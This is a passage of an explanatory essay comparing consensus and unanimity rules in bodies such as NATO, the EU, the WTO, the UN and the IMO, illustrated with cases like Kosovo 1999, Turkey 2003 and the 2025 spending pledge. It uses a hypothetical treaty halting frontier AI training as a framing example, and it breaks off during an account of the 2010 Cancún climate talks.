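# Consensus and unanimity in international decisions, and what the difference would mean for ending a halt on frontier AI

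## What consensus means and how it differs from unanimity

In international organisations, consensus means adopting a decision without a vote because no member formally objects. Unanimity is stricter, because every member entitled to decide must say yes. On 11 July 2025 a United Nations working group on the security of information technology adopted its final report by consensus. The United States disliked the report's references to gender and to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals but did not object, and afterwards it disassociated itself from four paragraphs. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper by two officials of the UN's disarmament office, describes the case.

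Suppose states had agreed to halt the training of AI systems above a stated level (no such agreement exists) and then had to decide whether to lift the halt. One government's silence would be enough to keep the halt in place under unanimity, but would help to end it under consensus.

### The written definitions

States that have written down a definition of consensus have defined it as the absence of objection. The earliest text in the table below dates from 1973, when the governments preparing the Helsinki conference on European security agreed rules that the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) later inherited. The Law of the Sea Convention followed in 1982, with a definition in Article 161 (United Nations, *Section 4. The Authority*), which governs the Council of the International Seabed Authority, the body that regulates mining on the deep seabed. The World Trade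 Organization (WTO) defines consensus in a footnote to Article IX of its founding agreement, quoted in Van den Bossche (2025), *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*. Ebo and Prizeman describe current usage in UN disarmament talks but don't offer it as a legal definition.

| Text | What has to be missing | Peculiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Helsinki rules (1973), later the OSCE's | An objection that a representative expresses and submits as an obstacle to the decision | A complaint alone is not enough |
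| Law of the Sea Convention, Article 161(8)(e) | "any formal objection" | The chair works out in advance whether there would be one |
| WTO Agreement, footnote to Article IX:1 | A formal objection by a member present at the meeting | Absent members cannot block |
| UN disarmament practice, per Ebo and Prizeman | A formal objection, "including by requesting a vote" | A state can block without opposing the text |

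The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes consensus the strictest decision rule for the 36-member Council of the International Seabed Authority. Procedural questions need a simple majority. Some questions of substance need two-thirds, others need three-quarters, and three matters need consensus: protecting developing countries from the economic effects of seabed mining, the rules for mining and for sharing its proceeds, and amendments to the part of the Convention that covers seabed mining. If members disagree about which rule applies to a question, they use the stricter one.

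The President of the Council has 14 days after a proposal is submitted to determine whether anyone would formally object. If someone would, the President has three days to set up a conciliation committee of up to nine members, which has 14 more days to report. The committee either recommends a text that can pass by consensus or sets out the grounds of the opposition. The text at ChanRobles Virtual Law Library shows that in 1994 states agreed to stop applying the two-thirds and three-quarters provisions. They did not change the definition of consensus.

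### Silence, the chair and the objection

The plainest difference between consensus and unanimity is that a member's silence blocks a decision only under unanimity. The WTO Agreement contains both rules. WTO bodies take ordinary decisions by consensus under Article IX:1, but an amendment to Article IX itself takes effect only when all members have accepted it, as Naidu (2026) points out in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*. If 165 of the 166 members want a change and the last never responds, an ordinary decision passes at the next meeting. The amendment cannot take effect until the last government accepts it, whether that government is hostile, divided at home or just busy.

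Whether silence helps a proposal's supporters or opponents also depends on how the chair puts the question. Under the original 1982 text of the Law of the Sea Convention, if a Council member objected to a seabed mining plan that the Authority's technical commission had backed, the objection went to conciliation. If conciliation failed, the plan counted as approved unless the Council *disapproved* it by consensus, not counting the states that had applied for or sponsored it. Any one of the other members could therefore save the plan by objecting to its rejection.

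The rules also differ in who establishes the result. Anyone with a list of members and a record of the yeses can check a claim of unanimity, but the chair has to judge whether there is consensus. According to the glossary of InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties, the chair relies on the views delegates have expressed and a subjective assessment of "the sense of the meeting". The chair then asks whether there is consensus and, if nobody formally objects, announces, "It is so decided." At the International Monetary Fund, the chair also ascertains the sense of the meeting in place of a formal vote. *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Lockwood Payton, 2010) notes that the word "consensus" does not appear in the Fund's by-laws, though Fund officials and scholars take this provision to mean consensus.

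What counts as an objection matters a great deal under consensus, but hardly at all under unanimity, where anything short of a yes blocks the decision. Criticism does not count. In 2013 France and the United Kingdom joined the consensus on a UN resolution about disarmament and development, and in the same statement called the resolution's idea of a "symbiotic relationship" between the two questionable. A request for a vote does count, at least in UN disarmament bodies, even when the state making it does not intend to vote no. The General Assembly once voted 146 to none on a report of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with Cuba, Iraq, Jordan, Sudan and Yemen abstaining. Lockwood Payton interprets the episode as a way for states to put tacit disapproval on record. In less formal settings the threshold is unpredictable. The political scientist Krick (2017) observes in *The Myth of Effective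 Veto Power under the Rule of Consensus* that some committees treat mumbling and frowning as opposition, while others recognise only a well-argued case.

WTO members are arguing about how consensus differs from unanimity. The chair's report on their July 2024 retreat on decision-making, as quoted by the trade newsletter WTTL, records a long discussion of consensus "with a focus on distinguishing it from unanimity". Australia has since proposed keeping the formal objection for fundamental decisions and applying a lower standard, the absence of *sustained* opposition, to procedural and administrative ones. Argentina's proposal concerns agreements that bind only some members. A member that objected to adding one to the WTO's rulebook would have to file written reasons, cite a vital national interest and carry the burden of proof. India and the African, Caribbean and Pacific states, among others,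 want to keep the existing text. Some reformers say they can get what they want by changing practice alone, but in Naidu's analysis any rewriting of the footnote needs acceptance by every member.

### A decision rule in its own right

In an interview with Novak, in *Comment s’arrêtent les décisions collectives*, the French sociologist Philippe Urfalino explains why he thinks it is a mistake to treat consensus as unanimity loosely applied. He starts from a sequence that recurs in very different groups. A committee discusses a question until a participant, usually one with some authority, such as the chair, speaks a little more solemnly and proposes what seems to be the outcome of the discussion. If a few people approve and the rest keep quiet, the proposal becomes the decision. If anyone disagrees, however discreetly, the proposal falls and the discussion resumes until somebody tries another.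 If every proposal meets an objection, the committee has to meet again.

Under what Urfalino calls "apparent consensus", or in English the rule of non-opposition, discussion ends when everyone in the room can see that nobody opposes the proposal. The group considers proposals one at a time, whereas a vote would usually set options against each other. The group can decide without anyone knowing how its members' preferences are distributed, though participants may guess.

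The deepest difference is between approval and consent, a distinction that Urfalino's article *The Rule of Non-Opposition* adds to the usual contrast with voting. A voter approves or disapproves, whereas a person who consents may approve without caring to say so, have reservations, be undecided, defer to colleagues who know more, or oppose the decision but lack arguments the others would accept. On this view, unanimity belongs with majority voting. Both rules set how many members must approve, which for unanimity is all of them, while non-opposition sets no number.

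Urfalino calls consensus a decision rule rather than a habit because a decision rule is whatever ends deliberation in a way that binds the group, and the observed absence of objections does that as well as a show of hands. Anthropologists tended to call the practice "informal unanimity", which Urfalino considers a refusal to describe it. The practice is easy to overlook. Two political scientists, Steiner and Dorff, followed a party in a Swiss canton through a year of meetings and found that about a third of some 200 decisions fitted none of the categories they had prepared. Participants can also misidentify it, as did the members of the French commission that authorises medicines, who worked by non-opposition for two decades and thought of it as unanimity.

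Krick uses the term tacit consent for decisions in which nobody votes and nobody openly dissents. The group can skip the vote because silence is enough, and without a vote its members consent only passively. The chair completes the process by confirming the decision in the group's name. Krick calls this "a decision-making rule in its own right", partly because people who break it face consequences even where it is unwritten. For example, a member who presses for a vote while the others are still working towards a compromise can lose standing with them.

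Krick also distinguishes the two rules because an observer who mistakes tacit consent for unanimity will assume that every participant supports the result, and will be surprised when some treat it as less than binding. Support for a decision made by tacit consent can range from full agreement to a bare majority, and in extreme cases one member has dominated the rest.

Much of the close observation behind these accounts comes from small groups that meet face to face, and governments negotiating under written rules may well behave differently. But the treaty texts support Urfalino and Krick on the central point, since none of the four definitions in the table mentions agreement.

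### Present and voting, without a vote, veto

Three expressions from the practice of voting need fixing before an example.

Members "present and voting" are those that vote yes or no. Abstainers and absentees are not counted, so a two-thirds majority of members present and voting can be far smaller than two-thirds of the membership. The UN General Assembly counts votes this way. According to United Nations notes on the Assembly's rules of procedure, majorities of the whole membership matter only for decisions made outside its meetings, such as calling a special session, when there is no quorum to measure against.

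"Adopted without a vote" means that no votes were counted. Lockwood Payton cites a legal scholar who in 1974 put such resolutions in the same category as consensus, and the two often do coincide. They were treated as different in 2023, after a UN working group had agreed a framework on ammunition management from which Russia and Belarus dissociated themselves. Russia wanted the record to state that there had been no consensus. Other delegations resisted, and after long negotiations the group's text was recorded in the procedural report as adopted "without a vote" rather than "by consensus".

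A unanimous decision can also fall short of consensus. In 2018, states reviewing the UN programme against the illicit trade in small arms adopted their outcome document by 98 votes to none. Ebo and Prizeman do not count this as consensus in the strictest sense, because states had first voted on two disputed paragraphs about ammunition.

A veto is one member's power to stop a decision that all the others would let pass. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold one by treaty. In a consensus body, a single objector has what critics call a de facto veto, and its strength depends on whether the others can resort to a vote. Krick argues that this power is weaker than it looks, and uses the word "veto" only for dissent that comes at the end of the process and stops the proposal, not for objections raised during the debate.

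### Ten states

Suppose a body of ten states is considering a proposal. Six are in favour, three are indifferent and will abstain if it comes to a vote, and one would prefer the proposal to fail but has not decided whether to say so.

| Rule | The reluctant state keeps quiet | The reluctant state opposes openly |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Fails, with 6 yeses out of 10 | Fails |
| Consensus | Passes | Fails |
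| Two-thirds of members present and voting | Passes, 6–0 | Passes, 6–1 |
| Two-thirds of all members | Fails, one vote short of 7 | Fails |

Under unanimity, winning over the reluctant state would give the six supporters only seven yeses. They would still have to get three governments that do not care about the subject to instruct their delegates to vote yes. Under consensus, those three need do nothing, and the outcome depends on whether the reluctant state objects. Under a two-thirds vote of those present and voting, its objection alone would not block the decision. If the three indifferent states abstain, seven states vote, five yeses are enough, and there are six. The reluctant state could block the decision only by persuading all three to join it in voting no, which would make the count 6–4, short of two-thirds.

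Even if only one state favours a proposal and the other nine are indifferent, it passes by consensus because none of them objects. Under unanimity it would fail, because it would need yes votes from all ten.

Something close to the ten-state example happened at the World Health Organization in May 2025. Its members had negotiated a pandemic agreement for three years, and Third World Network reported hopes that a committee of the annual assembly would approve it by consensus. Reuters (2025) reported that Slovakia, whose prime minister was sceptical of Covid-19 vaccines, called for a vote instead. The committee approved the agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, including Slovakia's, and 46 states absent.

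TASR's *World Health Assembly Approves Pandemic Agreement, Slovakia Abstains* gives the threshold as a two-thirds majority of 83 votes. That figure fits a count of only the 124 states that voted yes or no, since two-thirds of 124 is a little under 83. If abstainers had counted as well, the agreement would have needed 90 votes, which it also had. It would have failed under strict unanimity because 57 states abstained or stayed away, although none voted against it. It would have passed by consensus if Slovakia had not requested a vote. The request changed very little, as the full assembly adopted the agreement the next morning "in a blink of an eye", according to Think Global Health.

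### Is the distinction only verbal?

A sceptic can reply that consensus and unanimity differ only in etiquette, since one determined member can block a decision under either. Lockwood Payton comes close to that view in writing that consensus "in its purest form would imply unanimity". WTO practice is good evidence for it. In February 2024, the 126 parties to an agreement on investment facilitation asked the WTO's ministerial conference to add it to the organisation's rulebook. The agreement would have bound only those parties, but India refused to join the consensus, so the conference did not add it. Van den Bossche, a former chair of the WTO's appeals body, writes that any of the 166 members has this power. For most decisions, the WTO Agreement allows a vote when consensus fails, but members have hardly ever held one in thirty years. For additions of this kind, the WTO Agreement requires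 a decision "exclusively by consensus".

The sceptic is right that, where there is no vote to fall back on, a state willing to object publicly and keep objecting can block a decision under consensus just as it can under unanimity.

The two rules differ on whether a government that dislikes a text but keeps quiet prevents consensus. Lockwood Payton's strict version requires that no member would vote against the measure if it had the chance, so such a government defeats consensus. Under the WTO's footnote, its silence lets the text through. Lockwood Payton finds it puzzling that an organisation whose 153 members at the time had such different interests almost never voted. Much of the puzzle goes away if silence is enough for consensus, because members then do not have to share a view of a proposal, only refrain from objecting to it.

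Even India had to attend and object to block the agreement, and it had to do so again as the request came back to the WTO's General Council six times between March 2024 and February 2025. South Africa and Türkiye eventually joined it in objecting. Throughout, the agreement's supporters, including 90 developing countries, knew which members to blame. If the addition had required written acceptance from every member, India could have stopped it simply by not submitting one.

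## Silence procedures in NATO, the EU and the United Nations

A silence procedure lets a body reach consensus without holding a meeting. The chair sends every member a written text with a deadline, and the text counts as adopted if nobody objects in time. NATO, the EU and the OSCE use the procedure routinely, and the UN General Assembly resorted to it in 2020, when the pandemic kept delegates from meeting in person. The chair only has to check whether an objection has arrived, rather than judge the "sense of the meeting".

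### From draft to decision

NATO's consensus rule comes from custom. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 requires "unanimous agreement" to invite a new member but contains almost nothing else about how the allies decide. NATO (2023) describes consensus as the sole basis for its decisions since 1949 and adds that the alliance does not vote.

The defence analyst Leo Michel describes NATO's procedure in a 2024 memo for the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI). The Secretary General, the international staff or an ally makes a proposal. Diplomats then discuss it in committees, in the national missions at headquarters and in the capitals, and most of the real deciding happens in these discussions. If some ambassadors still can't give their governments' final position at the meeting, the Secretary General or the committee chair circulates the text and sets a deadline. The text is approved unless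 an ally notifies the staff in writing before the deadline that it objects. A single objection normally sends the text back to the committee for more work.

NATO's Secretary General can start a silence procedure without anyone's permission. In February 2003 a journalist asked Lord Robertson, then Secretary General, which countries had proposed one. Robertson said he had proposed it himself because that was the Secretary General's prerogative (NATO transcript, 2003). But he could not overrule an objection.

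The OSCE gives its members an extra chance to object. Under its 2006 rules of procedure, the chair has to propose the silence procedure during a meeting and announce exactly when the silence period will end. A state that objects at that meeting prevents the procedure from starting. Once it has started, a written amendment breaks the silence just as an objection does, so a state that only wants to change one sentence still blocks the whole text.

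By tradition, NATO does not tell the public which ally broke silence, but the objecting government writes to the alliance under its own name. According to the FOI memo, allies also leak their own or one another's positions when it suits them. Dial (2022) is therefore too strong in describing objections as anonymous in *To Protect the Pledge*. NATO also has no formal abstention, so an ally can only send a letter of objection or stay silent.

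*NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* (Gallis, 2003), a report for the US Congress based mainly on interviews with officials, distinguishes consensus from unanimity in the same way as the treaty texts in the previous section. NATO does not seek unanimity, which "would require an actively stated vote in favor". People inside the alliance have been less careful with the words. Robertson treated the two as the same when he told reporters that NATO operated "by consensus, and by unanimity".

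### Greece and the Kosovo war

In 1999 NATO went to war against Yugoslavia over Kosovo without authorisation from the UN Security Council. Polls showed that about 95 per cent of Greeks opposed the intervention. According to Gallis, every allied government knew that Greece was "immensely uncomfortable" with the decision. Greece still did not object, but it kept its forces out of the combat missions. It was free to do so because an ally that joins a consensus to launch an operation has no firm duty to take part.

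Michel argues in *NATO Decisionmaking* (August 2003) that if the ambassadors had needed to approve the war by a show of hands, domestic pressure might have forced the Greek government to vote against it, and one or two other reluctant allies might have followed. Nobody can test this, and Michel was writing in defence of the consensus rule. Still, a strict unanimity rule would have required Greece to vote for a war that nearly all Greeks opposed, while the silence procedure required only that it not send a letter of objection.

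An ally could also approve a whole class of targets by staying silent once, without having read a list of them. The allies had divided the air campaign into three phases and authorized Javier Solana, then Secretary General, to start, suspend or end the first. According to Gallis, the allies' council had to consent to each move from one phase to the next but, contrary to press reports, did not approve targets one by one. The governments directly involved mostly settled disagreements about particular targets among themselves.

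### Turkey, February 2003

Four years later the procedure failed publicly. In mid-January 2003, with a war against Iraq approaching, the United States suggested that NATO's military staff start planning the defence of Turkey, which borders Iraq. Belgium, France, Germany and at first Luxembourg resisted, arguing that planning would signal that NATO accepted the war as inevitable while the UN was still debating it.

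After three weeks of argument, on Thursday 6 February, Robertson put a package of planning tasks under silence until early the following week. He had adjusted the package to take account of what the allies had said, and he told reporters that it would go into effect automatically if nobody broke silence. He refused to name the countries that disagreed. ("I didn't mention the words Belgium, Germany or France.")

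The secrecy did not last the weekend. VOA's *Belgium Vows to Continue to Block NATO Plan to Defend Turkey* (2003) reported that the Belgian foreign minister had gone on television to announce that his country would block the plan, and that he expected France and Germany to back him. On Monday morning all three lodged formal objections. RFE/RL (2003) reported that Turkey asked the same day for consultations under Article 4 of the treaty, which any ally may request when it feels threatened. (Michel's later accounts put the Turkish request before the silence procedure, but the reports from that week show that the clock was already running.)

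Robertson, as chair, counted silence as agreement when he commented on the result: "Three countries have broken silence; therefore, 16 countries agree with tasking." One of the sixteen was Luxembourg, which had resisted the same planning a few weeks earlier. Its silence could mean that it had changed its mind or just that it had stopped arguing.

Gallis thinks the number of objectors decided the matter. A silence procedure works best when only one government has an objection, because that government may hold back its letter to avoid being isolated. Three governments could avoid isolation by writing together.

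The other allies then moved the question to the Defence Planning Committee, where the 18 of them sat without France, as the United States had urged. France could not object there because it had left NATO's integrated military structure in 1966 and had no seat on the committee. Germany was willing to help Turkey and dropped its opposition, leaving Belgium as the only objector.

Belgium still had enough leverage to win concessions in return for its consent. The committee spent 16 February on amendments Belgium had proposed. In Robertson's account of the outcome (NATO, 2003), the 18 allies reaffirmed their support for the UN process and said the measures were purely defensive and did not prejudge any later decision. Planning went ahead for surveillance aircraft, missile defences and protection against chemical and biological weapons, and the committee authorised the deployments on 19 February.

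A journalist asked Robertson whether all 19 allies would have made the same decision. He replied that he would have preferred a decision by all 19. The committee had followed the consensus rule exactly, and France could not block its decision, but some in Washington and elsewhere wondered whether the manoeuvre had weakened the principle of consensus. The manoeuvre would not work today, because France rejoined the military structure in 2009 and the allies dissolved the committee in 2010.

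### Spain, June 2025

In a more recent case, Secretary General Mark Rutte sent the 32 allies a draft declaration on 18 June 2025, a week before a summit in The Hague. It committed them to spending 5 per cent of GDP on defence and related purposes by 2035, with 3.5 per cent for core military needs and 1.5 per cent for things like infrastructure. LaPresse (2025), relying on the Spanish newspaper *El País*, reported that the text would have become final if no country had objected. The Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, broke the silence the next day with a letter calling the target unreasonable and counterproductive. His government said that it did not want to veto the declaration or stop other countries from adopting the goal, but it refused to be bound by the goal itself.

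Three days of bargaining changed one word of the draft. According to AFP's *NATO strikes spending deal, but Spain exemption claim risks Trump ire* (2025), "we commit" became "allies commit". Sánchez (2025) then wrote to Rutte that Spain would accept the new draft "in the understanding that" its commitment was to deliver the military capabilities NATO had asked for, whatever share of GDP they cost. The Spanish government put that share at 2.1 per cent in La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez's speech following the agreement reached between Spain and NATO* (2025).

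The allies disagreed about whether the pledge applied to Spain. Diplomats at NATO told AFP that it did, with no exemption, while officials in Madrid said that the new wording covered only the countries that opted in. AFP's *Spain publishes NATO letter to back spending exemption claim* (2025) reported that Sánchez published a letter from Rutte to support the Spanish reading. The final wording in NATO's *The Hague Summit Declaration* (2025), "Allies commit to invest 5% of GDP annually", allows either reading. European Pravda's *NATO declaration on Ukraine and defence spending* (2025) took it to cover all members without exception.

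The same declaration promises continued support for Ukraine, which European Pravda considered directly contrary to Hungarian policy. Spain had broken silence over a number and obtained ambiguous wording, but Hungary did not block the passage on Ukraine, and its name appears under the text like everyone else's.

### The EU and the voting rule underneath

NATO makes all its decisions by consensus, so an ally that breaks silence can expect to keep blocking a decision until somebody persuades it or finds a way to act without it. An objection can be much weaker in the EU, because the silence procedure is used with several voting rules.

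The Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states meet, calls its silence procedure a "simplified written procedure" in Article 12(2) of its rules of procedure. The Presidency, the member state that chairs the Council for six months, can use it for four purposes: replies to questions from members of the European Parliament, appointments to two advisory committees, decisions to consult other institutions where the treaties require it, and foreign policy texts sent over a secure network called COREU. The Presidency sets the deadline according to urgency, and one objection from a Council member prevents adoption.

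Most uses of the silence procedure are routine. In a notice dated 23 July 2026, for example, the Presidency proposed using it for a batch of replies to parliamentary questions (Council of the EU, *Simplified Written Procedure*, 2026). The Council also has an ordinary written procedure, in which governments cast votes, for adopting acts on urgent matters (Council of the EU, *Council Decision amending the Council's Rules of Procedure*, 2022).

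The treaties determine what happens if a government objects. Foreign policy decisions normally need unanimity, though in the EU a decision can be unanimous even if some states abstain. Appointments to the two advisory committees need a qualified majority. This means at least 20 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, because the member states propose the candidates rather than the European Commission. Purely procedural decisions need a simple majority of 14 states.

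Any government can end a silence procedure in the Council by objecting, but it has a veto only if the text needs unanimity. Suppose 26 governments accept a text and one objects. If the text is a list of committee members, the Council can put it on the agenda of its next meeting and adopt it by qualified majority, so the objector has gained a delay and perhaps a discussion. If the text is a foreign policy position that needs unanimity, the objector can vote against it at the meeting, and the position fails.

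In the first case, silence is therefore a faster procedure that any member can block, and in the second it takes the place of the decision rule itself. Gallis contrasts NATO, which works by consensus, with the EU, which seeks unanimity on key questions, but the difference is smaller than it looks because EU governments also adopt foreign policy texts by staying silent.

### The General Assembly in 2020

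The UN General Assembly normally decides at meetings, where delegates vote if they cannot agree on a resolution. Most questions need a simple majority of those voting, and important ones need two-thirds. The pandemic made meetings impractical in March 2020, so decision 74/544 of 27 March authorised the Assembly's President to circulate draft decisions to all 193 members under a silence procedure of at least 72 hours. A draft was adopted if nobody broke the silence, and the Assembly would take note of it when it could meet again.

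Within a week, the Assembly had used the procedure to adopt a resolution calling for global solidarity against the virus. A competing Russian text, which also criticised unilateral sanctions, failed because several delegations objected. At an ordinary session, Russia could have demanded a vote on its draft, though it would probably have lost. Under the silence procedure, the supporters of a text that met an objection could not demand a vote, however large their majority.

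The best-known case in which states broke silence came in June 2020, over the declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary. After months of negotiation, the President of the General Assembly put the text under a silence procedure. Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States objected to the phrase "shared vision of a common future", which resembled a slogan of the Chinese Communist Party. China defended the wording. The President sought a compromise, and the declaration that the Assembly adopted on 21 September refers to the common future of present and coming generations but omits the words "shared vision".

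Critics complained that the procedure gave every member a veto that none of them has in the Assembly hall. They were right, because the Assembly had borrowed the procedure without the vote that follows an objection to an appointment in the EU. It could not hold such a vote in the spring of 2020 because it was not meeting in New York. Critics also complained that states lost the public part of the Assembly's work, in which delegates explain their positions before and after a decision and can propose amendments from the floor. States could still send letters, but these are a poor substitute for debate because the other side does not have to answer.

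The arrangement was defensible because it was temporary and the alternative in March 2020 was for the Assembly to adopt nothing. The anniversary declaration also changed little after the silence was broken, because the six objectors disputed only one phrase. A dispute over substance would have been harder to resolve in writing.

### When one objection is not enough

A silence procedure can work without giving each member a veto. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has used such a procedure, called tacit acceptance, since the 1970s. The main example is Article VIII of the 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea.

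The 1960 version of that convention required two-thirds of the parties to accept an amendment before it could take effect. Governments were slow to do the paperwork, and a series of amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 never entered into force. Under the 1974 convention, silence counts as acceptance for amendments to the technical chapters. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee first adopts an amendment by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. The parties then normally have two years to object, though the committee can shorten this to as little as one year. The amendment is accepted unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose combined merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. It takes effect six months later for every party that did not object.

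Suppose the convention had 150 parties. Sixty approve of an amendment and write to say so, ten object, and the other eighty never reply.

| Rule | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit acceptance by two-thirds (the 1960 rule) | 100 acceptances | Fails, 40 short |
| Tacit acceptance (the 1974 rule) | No more than 50 objections, and objectors with less than half of world tonnage | Takes effect for 140 parties |
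| Silence procedure of the NATO type | No objections | Fails |

The first two rules give opposite results because they treat the eighty governments that did nothing differently. Under the third rule, the ten objectors decide the result, though one objection would have been enough. The tonnage test, which I have assumed the ten objectors don't meet, gives extra weight to the few countries with very large shipping registers.

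Under tacit acceptance, silence can bind states to changes in technical rules such as lifeboat specifications. But amendments to the convention's articles and to its first chapter, which covers general provisions such as surveys and certificates, still need explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties.

A treaty that halted AI training would need a similar boundary, and it would matter which side of it held the limit on computing power used for training. If the limit were in a technical annex open to tacit acceptance, a committee could raise it step by step, and governments that never replied would help to end the halt. Putting the limit in the main text would mean that their silence helped to keep the halt in place.

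### Is silence just inattention?

One objection to all these procedures is that a silent government may not have read the text. The deadline may fall over a weekend, the one diplomat who follows the subject may be ill, or the ministry at home may never answer.

The usual reply is that diplomats negotiate texts before putting them under silence, and the cases above mostly support this. The allies had debated the defence of Turkey for three weeks before Robertson set his deadline. In the EU, the member states' ambassadors examine draft replies and appointments before the Presidency circulates them. Greece knew in 1999 that its allies were about to go to war. On contested questions, a government's silence is usually deliberate, even if it doesn't reveal what the government thinks.

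The reply is weaker for routine business. Michel counts thousands of NATO decisions a year, all tied in some way to the consensus procedure, and no government can study each one carefully. It is weaker still at the UN, where some missions have only a handful of diplomats to cover everything, and 72 hours is a short time to get instructions from a distant capital. It hardly applies at the IMO, because tacit acceptance was meant to stop inattentive governments from holding up amendments. Negotiation beforehand also protects only those who took part. A late change to a draft, such as the single word that settled the Spanish dispute, can matter more than months of earlier talks.

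### The settings that change the result

| Procedure | Time to object | What stops adoption | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | The chair decides; four days in February 2003 | One written objection | More negotiation, with no vote |
| OSCE | The chair announces it at a meeting | One written objection or amendment | More negotiation |
| EU Council | The Presidency decides, by urgency | One objection | A decision under the treaty's voting rule |
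| UN General Assembly, 2020 | At least 72 hours | One objection | More negotiation, with no meeting at which to vote |
| Safety of Life at Sea, technical chapters | Normally two years | Objections from over a third of parties, or from half of world tonnage | The amendment fails |

A short deadline favours whoever wrote the text. During the Kosovo war the allies usually made decisions within 48 hours, which left a doubtful government little time to consult its parliament or find other governments that shared its doubts. A longer deadline gives opponents more time to read the text and organise against it. Belgium needed only a weekend to do so in 2003, but it already knew who its partners were.

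The effect of a silence procedure can depend most on how many objections are needed to block a proposal. Michel proposed that any NATO ally that felt threatened could request defence planning, and that the request would pass automatically unless a *consensus* of the other allies objected. Under this rule, Turkey would have had its planning at once in February 2003, because 16 of the 19 allies did not object. This resembles the original seabed mining rule, under which a single state could save a mining plan by refusing to join in rejecting it. Michel acknowledged that some allies would fear provocative requests based on imagined threats, but answered that no ally had ever made a frivolous one. However, a single objection could stop such requests at the time, so that record is weak evidence of how allies would behave without that check.

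None of these procedures requires an objector to give reasons. A NATO ally only has to state in writing that it opposes the text. Argentina's proposal at the WTO, which calls for written reasons and a burden of proof, would go much further. A duty to give reasons would help the chair find an amendment, as the objection to one phrase did with the anniversary declaration. But it would not stop a determined government from blocking a decision unless someone else could reject its reasons as inadequate.

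Publicity can help or hurt a government in a silence procedure. NATO does not usually name objectors, which makes it easier for a member to break silence without a public quarrel. It also records no vote, which makes it easier to stay silent without having to defend a yes at home. Greece benefited from the lack of a recorded vote in 1999. Sánchez, who governed with a left-wing partner hostile to military spending, wanted publicity in 2025 and published the correspondence himself.

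## How chairs declare consensus when someone objects

At a meeting, unlike in a silence procedure, the chair has to judge within seconds whether a delegate who is complaining or waving a nameplate has formally objected. Since 2010, chairs at UN environmental conferences have several times declared consensus despite such signs of objection, and the decisions have stood.

### Before and after the gavel

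A chair first sounds out delegations, mostly in private, to learn who would accept a text and what might persuade the others. The chair then issues a final draft. Raman reports in *Cancun texts adopted, overriding Bolivia's objections* that delegates at the 2010 climate conference had three hours to review the drafts before they met to discuss them. The Mexican presidency had offered the package on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

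In the plenary, the chair presents the text, asks whether anyone objects, pauses and bangs the gavel. The chair decides how long to pause.

A delegation that wants to stop the decision raises its nameplate, usually called its flag, to ask for the floor. The chair controls the order of speakers and may not call on it in time. A point of order, which is a complaint about procedure, is stronger because it takes precedence over the list of speakers and the chair has to rule on it at once. Under draft rule 34 of the climate talks, a delegation can appeal against the ruling, and the meeting settles the appeal by a simple majority. In *Guest post* (2024), Depledge, a Cambridge researcher who once worked for the UN climate secretariat, records very few such votes, none of them at the main annual conference. An appeal is of little use to a lone objector because most of the delegates voting on it want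 the text.

After the chair gavels a decision through, a delegation can still make a statement, dispute that there was consensus and ask for its objection to be included in the session report, but none of this undoes the decision.

The delegate's words also matter. A 2002 memorandum by the UN's Legal Counsel, quoted in *Unanimity or standing aside?* (Rietig, Peringer and colleagues, 2023), lists formal objections, requests for a vote and challenges to the existence of consensus as things that prevent consensus. By that standard, a delegate can prevent consensus by announcing that there is none.

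### Why the climate talks supply most of the cases

Most environmental treaty bodies can vote if consensus fails. The climate talks can't vote on most matters, because of a dispute that began before their first conference, in Berlin in 1995. The 1992 climate convention required that conference to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus. The secretariat's draft rule 42 allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort, as is usual at the UN. Oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait rejected any voting on matters of substance. American lobbyists with links to the fossil fuel industry advised them and openly passed them notes during meetings. According to Depledge, the exporters wanted to be able to block a stronger treaty.

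The United States, France and other donors, though on the other side, helped them somewhat by insisting on consensus for decisions about money, which developing countries wanted to put to a vote.

Because adopting the rules required consensus, states that wanted a veto over decisions could get one by blocking adoption. Governments still apply the draft rules, except rule 42, at every session as if they had adopted them. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico tried to get around the deadlock by proposing to write a voting rule into the convention itself, which governments can amend by a three-quarters majority. The proposal never attracted enough support, and nobody has discussed it since 2018.

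When a state objects and further talks don't help, the chair must either let the text fail or declare consensus anyway. Chairs declared consensus over objections in the early climate talks. In 1992 governments adopted the UN climate convention while several OPEC members and Malaysia waved their nameplates in protest. Three years later Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, gavelled through the mandate for what became the Kyoto Protocol over the objections of a group of OPEC members (The Moscow Times, *Russia Challenges Consensus Rule at Heart of UN Climate Talks*).

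### Copenhagen and Cancún

In December 2009 the leaders of about two dozen countries wrote the Copenhagen Accord in the last hours of that year's conference. The Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, brought it to the plenary in the middle of the night. Six countries objected to both its contents and the way the leaders had written it. After hours of argument the conference "took note" of the accord, acknowledging its existence without adopting it. Rietig and colleagues attribute the failure partly to Rasmussen's unfamiliarity with the rules of procedure. A more experienced chair would also have struggled with six objectors and a text that most delegations had not helped write.

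A year later at Cancún, only Bolivia objected. The conference had two texts, one under the convention and one under the Kyoto Protocol. The Bolivian ambassador, Pablo Solón, said that the Kyoto text put off new binding targets for rich countries indefinitely. The text also took note of emission pledges listed in a document that did not yet exist. Solón said that if these were the Copenhagen pledges, they amounted to a cut of 13–17 per cent from 1990 levels and would lead to 4 degrees of warming.

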